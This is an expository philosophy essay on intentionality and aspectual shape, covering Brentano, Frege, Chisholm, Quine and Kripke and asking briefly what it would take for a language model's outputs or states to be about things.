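# Intentionality and Aspectual Shape: Whether Aboutness Requires a Mind, and What Follows for Attributing Beliefs to AI Systems

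## Aboutness and the terms used to describe it

Intentionality is the philosopher's word for aboutness, the property a thought, a sentence or a map has when it is about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of Ava, who looks at the sky and comes to believe that Hesperus is shining. Hesperus is an old name for the evening star, which is the planet Venus.

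This case involves four distinct things. Ava is the thinker. Her attitude is belief, as opposed to hope or fear. The content is what she believes, that Hesperus is shining. The object is what her belief is about, the planet Venus.

The attitude can change while the content stays the same, since Ava could also doubt or hope that Hesperus is shining. *Belief* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general pattern as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a proposition. A proposition is whatever a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. States that fit the pattern are propositional attitudes. In this sense, people believe whatever they take to be the case, including dull things such as that they have heads, whether or not they have reflected on it.

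Different contents can also concern the same object. Ava has heard the name "Phosphorus", which the ancients gave to the morning star, but she thinks it belongs to a different planet from Hesperus. So she believes that Hesperus is shining but does not believe that Phosphorus is shining. Both names refer to Venus, but the two contents present it in different ways. The logician Gottlob Frege called this way of presenting an object "sense", and the philosopher John Searle, writing about mental states, calls it "aspectual shape".

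Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, draws the same distinction for words, between their reference (the things they pick out) and their content. A cordate is a creature with a heart and a renate is a creature with kidneys. These happen to be the same animals, so "Dolly is a cordate" and "Dolly is a renate" match in reference word for word, but someone can learn the first without learning the second. Speaks reports that most philosophers think content determines reference, so two expressions with the same content must pick out the same thing. Beyond that, Speaks finds not even rough agreement, for instance about what sort of thing a content is.

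Things other than minds also have aboutness. Speaks's examples include a blue stripe on a map of South Bend, Indiana, which is about the St. Joseph River, and the needle of a fuel gauge, which is about the petrol in the tank. It is a separate question whether such things have aboutness in their own right or get it from the people who use them. Some mental states, on the other hand, may lack aboutness. Searle (1983), in *The nature of Intentional states*, counts beliefs, fears and desires as intentional, but not undirected anxiety or some kinds of elation. Here he disagrees with the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who took aboutness to be the mark of everything mental.

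### Getting things wrong

A state's content determines when it is accurate. Searle (1990), in *Intentionality and its Place in Nature*, gives the example of Robert, who believes that Ronald Reagan is President. The object of the belief is Reagan. The belief is true if Reagan is President, and Searle calls that state of affairs the belief's condition of satisfaction. A more common name, for beliefs and perceptions at least, is "accuracy condition".

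A belief can be about an object and still be false. Suppose that on another evening Venus has already set, and Ava mistakes the landing light of an aeroplane for it. She now believes that Hesperus is low in the west. Because this belief is about Venus, which is below the horizon, it is false. (She also falsely believes that the light is Hesperus.) This is misrepresentation, and a theory of aboutness has to allow for it. If a belief were about whatever caused it on a given occasion, Ava's first belief would be about the aeroplane, and it would be hard to say what she had got wrong about Venus.

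The other way a thought can go wrong is that the thing it is supposed to be about does not exist, as when someone believes that Zeus is angry. Searle would say that this belief has no intentional object. Other philosophers say that it has one, Zeus, who happens not to exist. The second usage is more useful, if only because it gives us a term for what the worshipper is thinking about. Speaks points out that "Zeus" still purports to name something, and suggests that it may do so because it has a content that fails to determine a reference.

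### Direction of fit

Desires are not true or false, but they too have conditions under which things turn out as they represent them. The usual explanation of how they differ from beliefs comes from a story in Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If all goes well, the two lists match. Suppose the man's list says "butter" but he comes home with margarine. His mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in his record, and he should change it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) describes the contrast as the detective amending the list and the shopper amending the basket.

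Philosophers now describe this as a difference in direction of fit. A belief is like the detective's list, which should fit the world, while a desire or an intention is like the shopper's list, which the world has to come to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* applies the distinction to things people say: assertions and predictions are like the detective's list, commands are like the shopper's, and thanking someone seems to have no direction of fit.

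The story is clear, but turning it into a theory has proved hard. In Searle's version, the belief is at fault when it doesn't match the world, but the world is at fault when it doesn't match a desire. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, asks what "fault" can mean. Suppose one person believes that it will rain tomorrow, another wants it to, and it stays dry. Neither the belief nor the desire matches the weather, and calling one mismatch the mind's failure and the other the world's is so far only a metaphor.

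The philosopher Michael Smith tried to do without the metaphor. He proposed that a belief that p tends to disappear when the believer perceives that not-p, while a desire that p tends to persist and to push the person to bring p about. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, gives counterexamples to both claims. Someone who wants a car to be red right now, and sees that it isn't, tends to give up that desire, perhaps for the different desire that it be red soon. Someone who has long trusted a friend may keep believing the friend is innocent however bad things look. Frost concludes that no single relation runs in two directions, and that Anscombe never thought one did. On Frost's reading, she was comparing a mistake in judgment with a mistake in performance, and so a state of mind with an action.

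Frost may well be right about the theory, but the contrast between the two lists still shows that we cannot tell from a state's content alone whether it is a belief or a desire. "There is butter in the basket" could be the content of either.

### Three words that look alike

An intention is a purpose or plan. If Ava intends to buy a telescope, her intention is about something and so has intentionality, but her beliefs and regrets have it just as much, and Speaks insists that intentions have no special place in the subject. The words "intention" and "intentionality" resemble each other by historical accident. "Intentionality" goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the image behind it is the mind aiming at a target as an archer does. English translations of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, can add to the confusion because they say that an experience "intends" a tree, meaning only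 that it is about the tree.

Intensionality, with an s, is a feature of sentences. The test is whether replacing one expression with another that refers to the same thing can make a true sentence false. "Hesperus has no moon" stays true when "Phosphorus" replaces "Hesperus". The same replacement can make "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" false, so the position after "believes that" is intensional.

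Speaks argues that intensionality is not a reliable test for intentional states, even though reports of belief are intensional. The sentence "the thick blue line represents the St. Joseph River" reports a case of aboutness, but it seems to stay true under any other name for the river. Other sentences are intensional but have nothing to do with aboutness. For example, it seems true that mammals are more prone to heart failure than flatworms because they are cordates, but false that they are more prone to it because they are renates.

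In *Intensional reports of Intentional states and speech acts* (1983), a later chapter of the same book, Searle warns more generally against reading features of a report back into the state it reports. If Ava's belief has an aspectual shape, presenting Venus in one way and not another, that is a fact about her belief, and the grammar of a neighbour's report cannot establish it.

### Consciousness, and beliefs held while asleep

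Several arguments about aboutness depend on consciousness, but the word "consciousness" is ambiguous. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, explain phenomenal consciousness through examples such as pains, visual experiences and feelings of sadness. There is something it is like to be in these states, and phenomenal consciousness is this felt side.

In another sense, information is conscious when the thinker can readily use it as a premise in reasoning, act on it rationally and report it. Philosophers call this access consciousness. They do not usually require the ability to report, because they want to allow that chimpanzees can have access consciousness.

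Phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness normally go together. Venus looks a certain way to Ava, and she can tell a friend that it is there. People with blindsight, who have lost sight in part of the visual field through brain damage, usually lack both for anything in that region, though some information still gets through. A patient shown a vertical line in the blind area reports seeing nothing but, when asked to guess between vertical and horizontal, may well guess right. Suppose another patient knew without prompting that the line was there and could reason from that knowledge, but had no visual experience of the line. She would have access without phenomenal consciousness. The case is imaginary, and philosophers who think that experience is a kind of information processing may deny that it is possible, but it shows that the two ideas differ. The difference matters for machines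 because an engineer can test whether information inside a system is available for its further calculations and answers, but there is no agreed test for whether there is anything it is like to be the system.

Beliefs can also be either occurrent or standing. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute. Her belief is occurrent when it is at the front of her mind, as when she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, and standing the rest of the time. Nearly everything a person believes at any moment is standing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, does not think about it for days, and then mentions it during a video about molluscs. Most people would say that Kai believed it the whole time, even while asleep.

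Mendelovici and Bourget do not treat standing beliefs as model cases of aboutness, because they think introspection reveals them less directly than it reveals a thought or a visual experience. They present this as a choice about terms, but anyone who ties aboutness to experience still has to explain how standing beliefs can be about things. If Ava still believes during dreamless sleep that Hesperus is a bright object in the sky, her belief seems to be about Venus while she is experiencing nothing.

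### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. The vector for "star" therefore starts out the same in "the evening star" and "the film star" but ends up different. From the last vector, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

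The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that govern these calculations. During training on text, an algorithm adjusts them bit by bit so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. In later training, people or automatic checks score the model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In ordinary use, the weights usually stay fixed while the vectors change with the text.

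Developers make a model into an agent by connecting it to tools. When the model's output contains a command, such as a web search, a surrounding program runs the command and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from the updated text.

### What there is to ask

Suppose someone asks a language model about the evening sky and it answers, "Hesperus is bright tonight." One question is what it would take for that sentence, or anything inside the model, to be about Venus. This is the general question of what aboutness is. It arises equally for a person such as Ava, whose brain is also a physical thing far from the planet.

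A theory could correctly identify the object of a thought and still fail to explain what fixes the aspect under which the thought presents it. Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, so a causal link to that planet alone would not explain why a thought presents it as the evening star.

Philosophers also disagree about whether either of these requires consciousness. Mendelovici and Bourget think that all genuine aboutness originates in experience. Others explain experience in terms of aboutness, and still others think that neither comes from the other.

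What AI systems have depends on the answers to all of these questions and on facts about the systems. There are more possible positions than "it understands" and "it doesn't". Someone might hold that a model's word "Hesperus" refers to Venus because of the people who wrote the text it learned from, but deny that the model believes anything about Venus. Someone else might grant that the model has a belief about Venus, but doubt that it represents Venus as the evening star in particular.

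## Brentano's directedness: objects that need not exist

Modern debate about aboutness goes back to two paragraphs in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*, which Brentano published in 1874. He wanted to establish psychology as a separate science, so he needed a criterion to distinguish its subject matter from that of physics. He proposed that mental phenomena have objects and physical phenomena do not. Judging, for example, means affirming or denying something, and loving, hating and desiring likewise each have an object.

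The passage contains three theses, on the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

- Mental states have objects, which are different from the states themselves.
- These objects have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence".
- All mental phenomena have aboutness, and nothing else does.

If mental states always have objects, it is hard to avoid saying something about inexistence. Readers can love Anna Karenina, a character in a novel. If love requires that there be something to love, then there must be something these readers love, and "inexistence" looks like a name for whatever it has instead of ordinary existence.

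### Two readings of "inexistence"

"Inexistence" could mean existing in something or not existing. Philosophers who read it as "non-existence" usually suppose that Brentano was worried about unicorns, which people think about even though there are none. They infer that he took the object of such a thought to be a special entity that exists only in the mind.

Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that Brentano placed the objects of thought in the mind because of his view of science, not to explain how we can think about things that don't exist, such as unicorns. For Brentano, phenomena are appearances, and science can study only appearances. Light, sound and heat, as we sense them, are only signs of an underlying reality that science cannot study. So when Ava hears a bell, her hearing is a mental phenomenon and the sound is a physical one, but both belong to her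 consciousness, and the sound is literally in the act of hearing it. Brentano was drawing on Aristotle, who held that an eye seeing something blue takes on its blueness without its matter.

On this view, the object of a thought is an appearance within that thought, whether the thought is about Pegasus or a real racehorse. The 1874 account doesn't distinguish objects that exist from objects that don't, so it is very unlikely to have been an answer to a puzzle about nonexistent objects.

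Crane's reading fits Brentano's wording well. Brentano offers "immanent objectivity" as another name for the same feature, and says that a mental phenomenon includes its object "within itself". But scholars still disagree. In *What's in a (mental) picture*, Voltolini discusses several interpretations and defends one on which the object helps to constitute the mental state, making it the state it is.

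Anyone who does not share Brentano's view of science will find it hard to accept that the objects of thought are in the mind. Ava's belief that Hesperus is shining ought to be about a planet, not an appearance inside her belief.

### Content, object and the revision of 1911

Brentano's students pressed this difficulty. In 1894 one of them, the Polish philosopher Kazimierz Twardowski, separated the content of a mental act from its object. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brentano, Franz Clemens (1838–1917)* (1998) illustrates the distinction with an example. If you see Jones, you are the subject, the object is Jones, who is outside your mind, and the content is a visual image inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski* compares this to Frege's distinction between sense and reference, except that Twardowski's contents are psychological.

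Michon explains in *Twardowski on Content and Meaning* that the distinction also let Twardowski deal with what philosophers called objectless presentations. Twardowski held that a worshipper's thought of Zeus has a content, which exists, and also an object, Zeus, who does not exist. He said the same of thoughts about objects that could not exist because their descriptions contradict themselves, such as a round square. Alexius Meinong, another of Brentano's students, later developed a general theory of objects that covered both the existent and the non-existent.

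Husserl agreed that the object of a thought lies outside the thought, but he would not add non-existent objects to the world. In a passage quoted in Crane's *Brentano on intentionality*, Husserl says that the god Jupiter is neither really in the mind nor outside it, because he "does not exist at all". There is only the act of thinking, with its content, so thinking about Jupiter cannot consist in a relation between the thinker and Jupiter. Husserl was also dissatisfied with Twardowski's notion of content. Later in the same work, in *§45 Presentational content*, he objects that a single split between content and object "will not remotely suffice", since someone might call several things besides the object the content.

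Brentano had changed his mind by 1911, when he republished part of the book with an appendix. He wrote there that if one house is larger than another, both houses must exist, but if someone thinks of something, only the thinker must exist. Indeed, a denial that there are unicorns is correct only if its object does not exist. Brentano therefore doubted whether thinking is a relation, and suggested calling it "quasi-relational". He thought people could go on saying that non-existent things "have being as objects", just as they say that the sun rises, so long as they don't take it literally.

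The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Brentano's later account of why thinking resembles a relation. When we think of John touching Mary, we think directly of John and indirectly of Mary. When we think of Mary rejecting unicorns, we think directly of Mary and indirectly of unicorns. The two thoughts have the same pattern, but John cannot touch Mary unless she exists, whereas Mary can reject unicorns even if none exist. The shared pattern explains why it is tempting to treat thinking as a relation, but not what thinking is instead. Crane complains, with some justice, that the word "quasi-relation" does little more than draw attention to the puzzle.

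### Three claims that cannot all be true

Kriegel (2007), in *Intentional Inexistence and Phenomenal Intentionality*, states the puzzle as three claims, each of which seems obvious by itself:

- We can represent things that do not exist.
- Nothing can bear a relation to what does not exist.
- Representing something involves, as part of what representing is, bearing a relation to it.

Any two of these claims imply that the third is false. Kriegel thinks the same problem underlies another oddity of thought. You can think of a parrot without thinking of a blue-eyed or brown-eyed one, but you cannot kick a parrot whose eyes have no particular colour, because there are no such parrots.

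If no one can represent what does not exist, then people who seem to be thinking of Bigfoot must be doing something else, perhaps not thinking at all. That would mean that someone can try to have a thought, seem to have it, and yet not have it, which Kriegel finds hard to believe. The puzzle also remains, because *seeming* to think of Bigfoot looks like a relation to Bigfoot too.

Bigfoot is supposed to be a large, hairy animal, so a thought about Bigfoot does not seem to be about an abstract object or an idea in the thinker's head, neither of which has hair. If we could think only about our own ideas, it would also be unclear how we could know anything about the world beyond them. The philosopher David Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real as this one, so someone might say that the thought is about a flesh-and-blood Bigfoot in one of those. This requires accepting a vast number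 of additional worlds, none of which could ever have been in causal contact with the thinker, and Kriegel takes some causal contact to be a precondition of representing anything.

We could instead allow relations to things that do not exist. Kriegel objects that this would make intentionality the only relation that can hold with something that doesn't exist. A defender might reply that lions are smaller than dragons, and being smaller has nothing to do with minds. Kriegel answers that this is short for "if there were dragons, lions would be smaller than them". "You are thinking of dragons" is not short for a similar conditional, since you are actually thinking of them.

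Some philosophers nevertheless accept that a thought can be related to an object that does not exist. McGinn, in *The Objects of Intentionality*, finds nothing strained in saying that the object of Jones's search does not exist at all. Marchesi (2021) argues that the case for requiring the terms of a relation to exist is weak, and that more than one kind of relation can hold without existing terms. These philosophers can also point to sentences about Zeus and Sherlock Holmes that seem plainly true. A theory with non-existent objects can count such sentences as true, whereas on Frege's theory they have no truth value, because the names refer to nothing, and on Bertrand Russell's they are false.

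The complaint about making an exception may matter less than Kriegel thinks. Brentano singled out mental phenomena because nothing else behaves as they do, so anyone who agrees with him should expect an exception somewhere. The more serious problem is having to say that there are things that do not exist, which many philosophers find unintelligible or incompatible with natural science.

Kriegel himself denies that representing is a relation. When Jim walks slowly, "slowly" describes how he walks, not a second thing called slowness to which he is related. Kriegel suggests that a person who thinks of Bigfoot is similarly thinking "Bigfoot-wise", and goes on to base this proposal on conscious experience. Kriegel admits that rewording a sentence shows only that the view makes sense and proves nothing about what thinking is. The argument for adopting the view is that the alternatives are worse.

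This solution has problems too. Since the late 1970s, most people trying to explain aboutness scientifically have looked for a natural relation, usually a causal one, between a state and what it represents. If representing is not a relation, they have been looking for the wrong thing. In *Intentionality*, Moran (2013) raises a different objection, that we experience a red object as separate from us and as having other sides that we can't currently see. An experience that merely occurs "redly" does not easily explain this.

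Part of the disagreement may be about which relation is meant. Bourget and Mendelovici (2024), in *Is Intentionality a Relation*, mention that Bourget has often defined intentionality as a non-factive relation, roughly one that can hold towards a content whether or not the content is true. The worshipper could be related to the content that Zeus is angry without being related to Zeus. But we would still need to explain how that content is about Zeus, and Kriegel's three claims can be restated for contents.

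### From mental states to sentences

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm brought a changed version of Brentano's problem into English-language philosophy in the 1950s. In *Perceiving* (1957), he starts from the ancient philosopher Diogenes, who could look for an honest man even if there were none, but could sit in his tub only if there was a tub. Chisholm thought he could state this contrast more precisely as one between sentences. He proposed three tests, and called a simple sentence "intentional" if it passes any of them.

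- **Existence.** The sentence contains a name or description, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that there is, or that there isn't, anything the name or description applies to. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes, and "Diogenes sits in his tub" fails.
- **Truth.** The sentence contains a clause that could be true or false, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true, or that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in India" passes. "He is able to visit India" fails, because if he is not able to, it follows that he doesn't.
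- **Substitution.** Replacing a name with another name for the same thing can make the sentence false, as in the case of Ava and Phosphorus.

Brentano's thesis then becomes the claim that we can describe everything non-psychological without intentional sentences, but that to describe believing, wanting or perceiving we need either intentional sentences or special terms that have no use outside psychology. People say that a cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12, but they could say instead that pressing the 7 and 5 keys produces a slip marked "12". Someone might try to avoid an intentional sentence about a man who takes something to be a deer by saying that his "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive". That sentence passes none of the tests for being intentional, but only because it uses a term invented for the purpose.

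To refute the thesis, someone would have to define belief, or something close to it, in non-intentional words. Chisholm examines several attempts, including A. J. Ayer's suggestion that thinking of a unicorn partly consists in being disposed to use symbols that designate unicorns. But "designates" is itself intentional, since the German word *Einhorn* designates unicorns whether or not there are any.

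Rudolf Carnap tried to define what a word applies to by what a speaker is willing to apply it to. Suppose that Karl, a German speaker, mistakes a fox for a dog and agrees that it is a *Hund*. By Carnap's definition, *Hund* then applies to the fox. We could fix this by asking what Karl has to *believe* about a thing before he will call it a *Hund*, but then we can no longer use the definition to explain belief.

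Other theorists said that a bell is a sign of food to a dog if it affects the dog in much the way that food would. Chisholm asks how similar the effects must be. If one shared effect is enough, every stimulus is a sign of every other, because all stimuli cause some neural activity. If all the effects must match, the bell is a sign of food only if the dog starts eating the bell.

Chisholm thought expectation was the most promising case. On one proposed definition, Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station if he is in a bodily state that meeting her would fulfil or not meeting her would disrupt. But Jones might mistake his aunt for a stranger, mistake a stranger for his aunt, or think he is at the bus station. Each repair to the definition adds a condition about what Jones perceives or believes. These failures do not prove that a better definition is impossible, and Chisholm claimed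 only that there is "some justification" for Brentano's thesis until someone finds one.

Chisholm's tests do not pick out the class of sentences that report aboutness. Knowing is surely a mental state with an object, but "Tom knows that Cicero denounced Catiline" implies that Cicero did, so it fails the truth test. Chisholm could reply that it passes the substitution test, since Tom may not know that Cicero was also called Tully. Seeing is a harder case for him. The novelist Romain Gary also published as Émile Ajar, and whoever saw Gary saw Ajar, whether they knew it or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, in this sense of "see", names for the same person can be swapped without changing whether a report of seeing is true, as in ordinary, non-intentional sentences, and that such reports also imply that there was somebody to see. Substitution can also change the truth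 of sentences that have nothing to do with aboutness, as in the case of the cordates and renates.

Brentano would not have recognised the project, because he was classifying phenomena. Crane points out that the notion of a propositional attitude entered philosophy with a 1904 paper by Russell, thirty years after the *Psychology*. Niel, in *Intencionalidade e Compromisso Lógico-Linguístico*, likewise objects to Chisholm's assumption that we should interpret mental concepts through semantic ones.

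### Quine's dilemma

W. V. Quine agreed with Chisholm that nobody can explain intentional words without using others of the same kind. In 1960 he argued that this leaves two options. We can keep belief and desire, accept that they need their own science, and give up physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Or we can keep physicalism and conclude that talk of belief and desire has no scientific basis.

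Quine chose physicalism. He thought that to report what someone believes, we imagine ourselves in that person's place and say what would come naturally to us there. We do this even for a mouse. Our purposes determine how far such a report may depart from anything the believer would say, so there is often no fact about whether it is correct. Quine was happy to keep using these reports in daily life, but he wanted them kept out of any description of what the world is ultimately like.

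Eliminative materialists later went further and denied that beliefs and desires exist. One difficulty for them is that chairs and cash registers seem to exist only because their designers believed and wanted certain things.

The dilemma holds only if our failure to define intentional words in physical terms shows that aboutness is not physical, which is questionable. Chemists did not discover that water is H2O by analysing the word "water". Many physicalists therefore reject both of Quine's options. They try to show how a purely physical system could have states that are about things, whether or not they can also translate the word "believes".

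### Is aboutness the mark of the mental?

The thesis that all and only mental phenomena have aboutness is false if some mental phenomena are not about anything, or if some non-mental phenomena are about something.

Pain is the standard example of a mental state without an object. If Ava enjoys a novel, her enjoyment is easy to tell from the novel, but it is much harder to say what her headache is about. Massin, in *Brentano on Sensation and Sensory qualities*, mentions the view that pain is "subjectively subjective", a sensing with no object distinct from itself. Specialists disagree about what Brentano's theory implies here. Tănăsescu argues that direction toward an object does not apply to sensations in Brentano's scheme, while Fréchette defends the view that sensations are intentional.

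The philosopher Michael Tye answers that a pain represents a part of the body. Phantom pains are good evidence for this. A person who has lost a foot may feel pain in it, and it is natural to say that the pain presents a foot that is no longer there, as we would expect on Brentano's later view. But this does not show that the pain consists only in representing the foot. Ned Block and others hold that the way an experience feels goes beyond anything it represents.

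Moods, like the undirected anxiety Searle mentions, are a harder case. A defender of Brentano can say that depression is about everything, and presents the whole world as bleak. This may be true of some depressions, but if "everything" can serve as the object whenever we fail to find one, the thesis may become empty. Richard Rorty concluded, more radically, that pains and beliefs have nothing in common except our refusal to call them physical. Noam Chomsky questioned the need for a criterion of the mental, since nobody looks for the mark of the chemical or the electrical.

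Sentences are the obvious counterexamples to the claim that only mental phenomena have aboutness. A printed sentence such as "Unicorns have one horn" is only ink on paper, yet it is about unicorns, which do not exist. The usual reply is that sentences get their aboutness from the people who use them. This changes the thesis to the claim that only mental phenomena have aboutness of their own.

When Brentano said that no physical phenomenon shows anything like intentional inexistence, he meant by "physical phenomena" colours, sounds and warmth as they appear in sensation. His remark may seem to contradict physicalists, who hold that minds are physical and therefore that some physical things are about others, but it does not address that view. It is quite plausible that a patch of blue, taken simply as something seen, is not about anything, but this doesn't tell us whether a brain state could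 be.

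## Sense and aspectual shape: the way an object is thought of

Brentano's hardest cases were thoughts about things that do not exist. Frege found a different difficulty in thoughts about existing objects. His essay "On Sense and Reference" (1892) sets out this difficulty, starting from statements of identity.

### Frege's puzzle

"Hesperus is Hesperus" has the form *a* = *a*, and nobody needs to look at the sky to find out that it is true. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" has the form *a* = *b*, and astronomers had to discover it. If a name does nothing except stand for the thing it names, this difference is hard to explain:

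1. All that a name contributes to what a sentence expresses is the thing it names.
2. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus.
3. So "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" express the same thing, that Venus is Venus.
4. But someone can know that Hesperus is Hesperus without knowing that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

If the two sentences expressed the same thing, anyone who knew one would know the other. So at least one step in the argument must be wrong, and Frege rejected the first.

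He had tried another solution in 1879, when he took "*a* = *b*" to mean that the signs "*a*" and "*b*" stand for the same thing. By 1892 he thought this made identity statements too trivial in a different way. People can use any sign for anything they like, so a statement that two signs stand for the same thing would tell us about our own conventions, whereas the astronomers had discovered something about a planet.

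In Frege's geometrical example, the lines *a*, *b* and *c* join the corners of a triangle to the midpoints of the opposite sides. All three lines cross at one point, so "the point where *a* and *b* cross" and "the point where *b* and *c* cross" pick out the same point. But this is a theorem that needs a proof. Each description gives a different way of arriving at the point, and the theorem is informative because it establishes that both ways lead to the same place.

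Frege therefore separated an expression's sense, which contains the way it presents a thing, from its reference. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true because the names have the same reference, and informative because they differ in sense. A whole sentence also has a sense, which Frege called a thought, meaning a content that is true or false, not an event in somebody's head.

### The telescope

Frege explained sense by imagining someone looking at the Moon through a telescope. The Moon stands for the reference, and the image that the lens casts inside the telescope stands for the sense. The image on the observer's retina stands for what Frege called an idea, the private picture or feeling that a word calls up in someone. The image in the telescope shows the Moon from only one side and depends on where the telescope is, but anyone can look at it, whereas each observer has a separate retinal image.

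Frege remarks that a painter, a horseman and a zoologist will probably connect different ideas with "Bucephalus", the name of Alexander the Great's horse. If the sense of the name were one of these ideas, a painter who asserted that Bucephalus was black and a zoologist who denied it would not be disagreeing, because the zoologist would be denying something other than what the painter had asserted. Since people can disagree about a horse, a sense has to be something that several people can grasp.

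A sense is also different from the object, since Ava has two ways of thinking of one planet, Venus. Some expressions even have a sense but no reference, such as Frege's example "the least rapidly convergent series". Mathematicians can prove that for every convergent series there is another that converges more slowly, so the phrase refers to nothing, but nobody could follow the proof without understanding the phrase.

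The comparison fails in one respect, because the image in a telescope is physical, whereas Frege thought senses were neither physical nor mental. He held that a thought such as Pythagoras's theorem is true whether or not anyone thinks it. On this view, different people can share the same thought, but the view doesn't explain how a mind grasps something outside space and time, a process Frege himself called mysterious.

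### What belief reports refer to

Kicking is a relation between two things, and it holds however anyone describes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of the French politician Jacques Chirac kicking Lionel Jospin, who was Prime Minister in 2001. If Chirac kicked Jospin, he kicked the man who was Prime Minister in 2001. Under a general rule that logicians trace to Leibniz, replacing a name with another name for the same thing never turns a true sentence into a false one. Reports of belief seem to break this rule, as Ava's case showed.

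Frege kept the rule and argued that the names change their reference. This already happens in quotation. In the sentence "'Hesperus' has eight letters", the first word refers to a word, so replacing it with "Phosphorus" makes the sentence false. Frege held that a name in a that-clause likewise refers to its usual sense instead of its usual bearer. On this view, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" refer to two different senses after "Ava believes that", so the rule does not apply to swapping them there.

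This is ingenious, but it fits some ordinary sentences awkwardly. Take "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining, and it is." Here "it" must refer to the planet, since senses do not shine, yet it seems to get its reference from "Hesperus", which Frege thinks refers here to a sense. The philosopher Donald Davidson found it incredible that words should change what they refer to merely because they follow "Galileo said that". A Fregean can answer that "it" refers to whatever planet the sense presents, so the Hesperus example is not decisive.

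We can also report beliefs in a way that lets us swap names for the same object without changing whether the report is true. Oedipus married Jocasta without knowing that she was his mother. "Oedipus believed that he was married to his mother" is false on its most natural reading, where the that-clause gives the content of his belief. This is a *de dicto* report, from the Latin for "about what is said". But it is true that Oedipus believed, of the woman who was his mother, that he was married to her. This is a *de re* report ("about the thing"), in which the speaker picks out the object in any convenient way and then says what the believer takes to be true of it.

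The same belief report can often be read in two ways. Apperly (1998), in the thesis *Children's mental representation of referential relations*, gives the example "Oedipus believes the Queen of Thebes is a spy". This might mean that Oedipus would put it in those words, or only that he suspects a certain woman whom the speaker knows to be the queen. Only the context can settle which is meant. Apperly also points out that if John goes to the fridge expecting to find Budweiser, it is correct to say that he believes there is beer in it.

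The ambiguity also arises outside talk of minds, in claims about necessity. Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, supposes that Jones's favourite number is 2. The number 2 could not have been odd, so Jones's favourite number is such that it is necessarily even. But it is not a necessary truth that Jones's favourite number is even, because he might have preferred 3.

*De re* reports are poor evidence for the view, held by some philosophers, that some beliefs are about their objects directly, with no mode of presentation. A speaker who says that Oedipus believed something *of his mother* leaves out how Oedipus thought of her, but Oedipus must have thought of her in some way.

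### A test for when two thoughts differ

Frege remarks in the 1892 essay that someone who did not know that the evening star is the morning star might hold a thought about the evening star to be true and the corresponding thought about the morning star to be false. Later philosophers turned this remark into a test, by which two sentences express different thoughts if someone who understands both could rationally accept one while rejecting or doubting the other at the same time.

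Each condition rules out a case in which different attitudes don't show a difference in content. Someone who does not know the word "gorse" may refuse to accept that gorse is prickly out of ignorance of English. Anyone can accept on Tuesday what they doubted on Monday, and a tired or muddled person can accept and reject the same thing at once. If we set these cases aside and someone like Ava still accepts one sentence and doubts the other, she must be taking different attitudes to two different contents.

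The test shows when two thoughts differ, but not what makes them different. A natural suggestion is that the sense of a name is a set of identifying properties. To one person "Aristotle" means the philosopher who taught Alexander the Great, and to another the philosopher from Stagira who studied with Plato. Kripke attributes this theory to both Frege and Russell, though he acknowledges that the Frege scholar Michael Dummett denied that Frege held it.

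Kripke objects that most people do not know enough for the theory to work. Many people who have heard of Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann could say only that each was a leading theoretical physicist. The same goes for "Cicero" and "Tully", two names for one Roman orator. But these people can sensibly wonder whether Feynman and Gell-Mann are one man or two. They attach the same description to both names and still have different thoughts by Frege's test. So either there is more to sense than description, or differences in sense do not explain what these people believe.

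### Kripke's Pierre

Kripke went on to question the whole practice of moving from what people accept to what they believe. He relies on two principles that almost everyone takes for granted:

- **Disquotation.** If a normal English speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to "*p*", then that speaker believes that *p*. A parallel principle holds for French and every other language.
- **Translation.** If a sentence is true in one language, a translation of it is true in the other.

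Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears wonderful things about a city called "Londres" and says "Londres est jolie". By the two principles, he believes that London is pretty. Later he moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without a dictionary. He learns that his new city is called "London", and he assents to "London is not pretty". He doesn't realise that this is the place he heard about in France, and he still stands by what he said in French. Does Pierre believe that London is pretty?

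If we deny that Pierre still believes that London is pretty, we have to say when he stopped believing it. He insists that he hasn't changed his mind, and he did believe it in France, where he was just like every other Frenchman who admired London from afar. If we instead deny that he believes that London is not pretty, we treat him differently from neighbours who speak the same English and know the same streets. Kripke imagines an electric shock that wipes out Pierre's French and his memories of France. Pierre would then be exactly like his neighbours, so he would believe that London is not pretty, but a shock that only destroys memories can hardly have given him a new belief.

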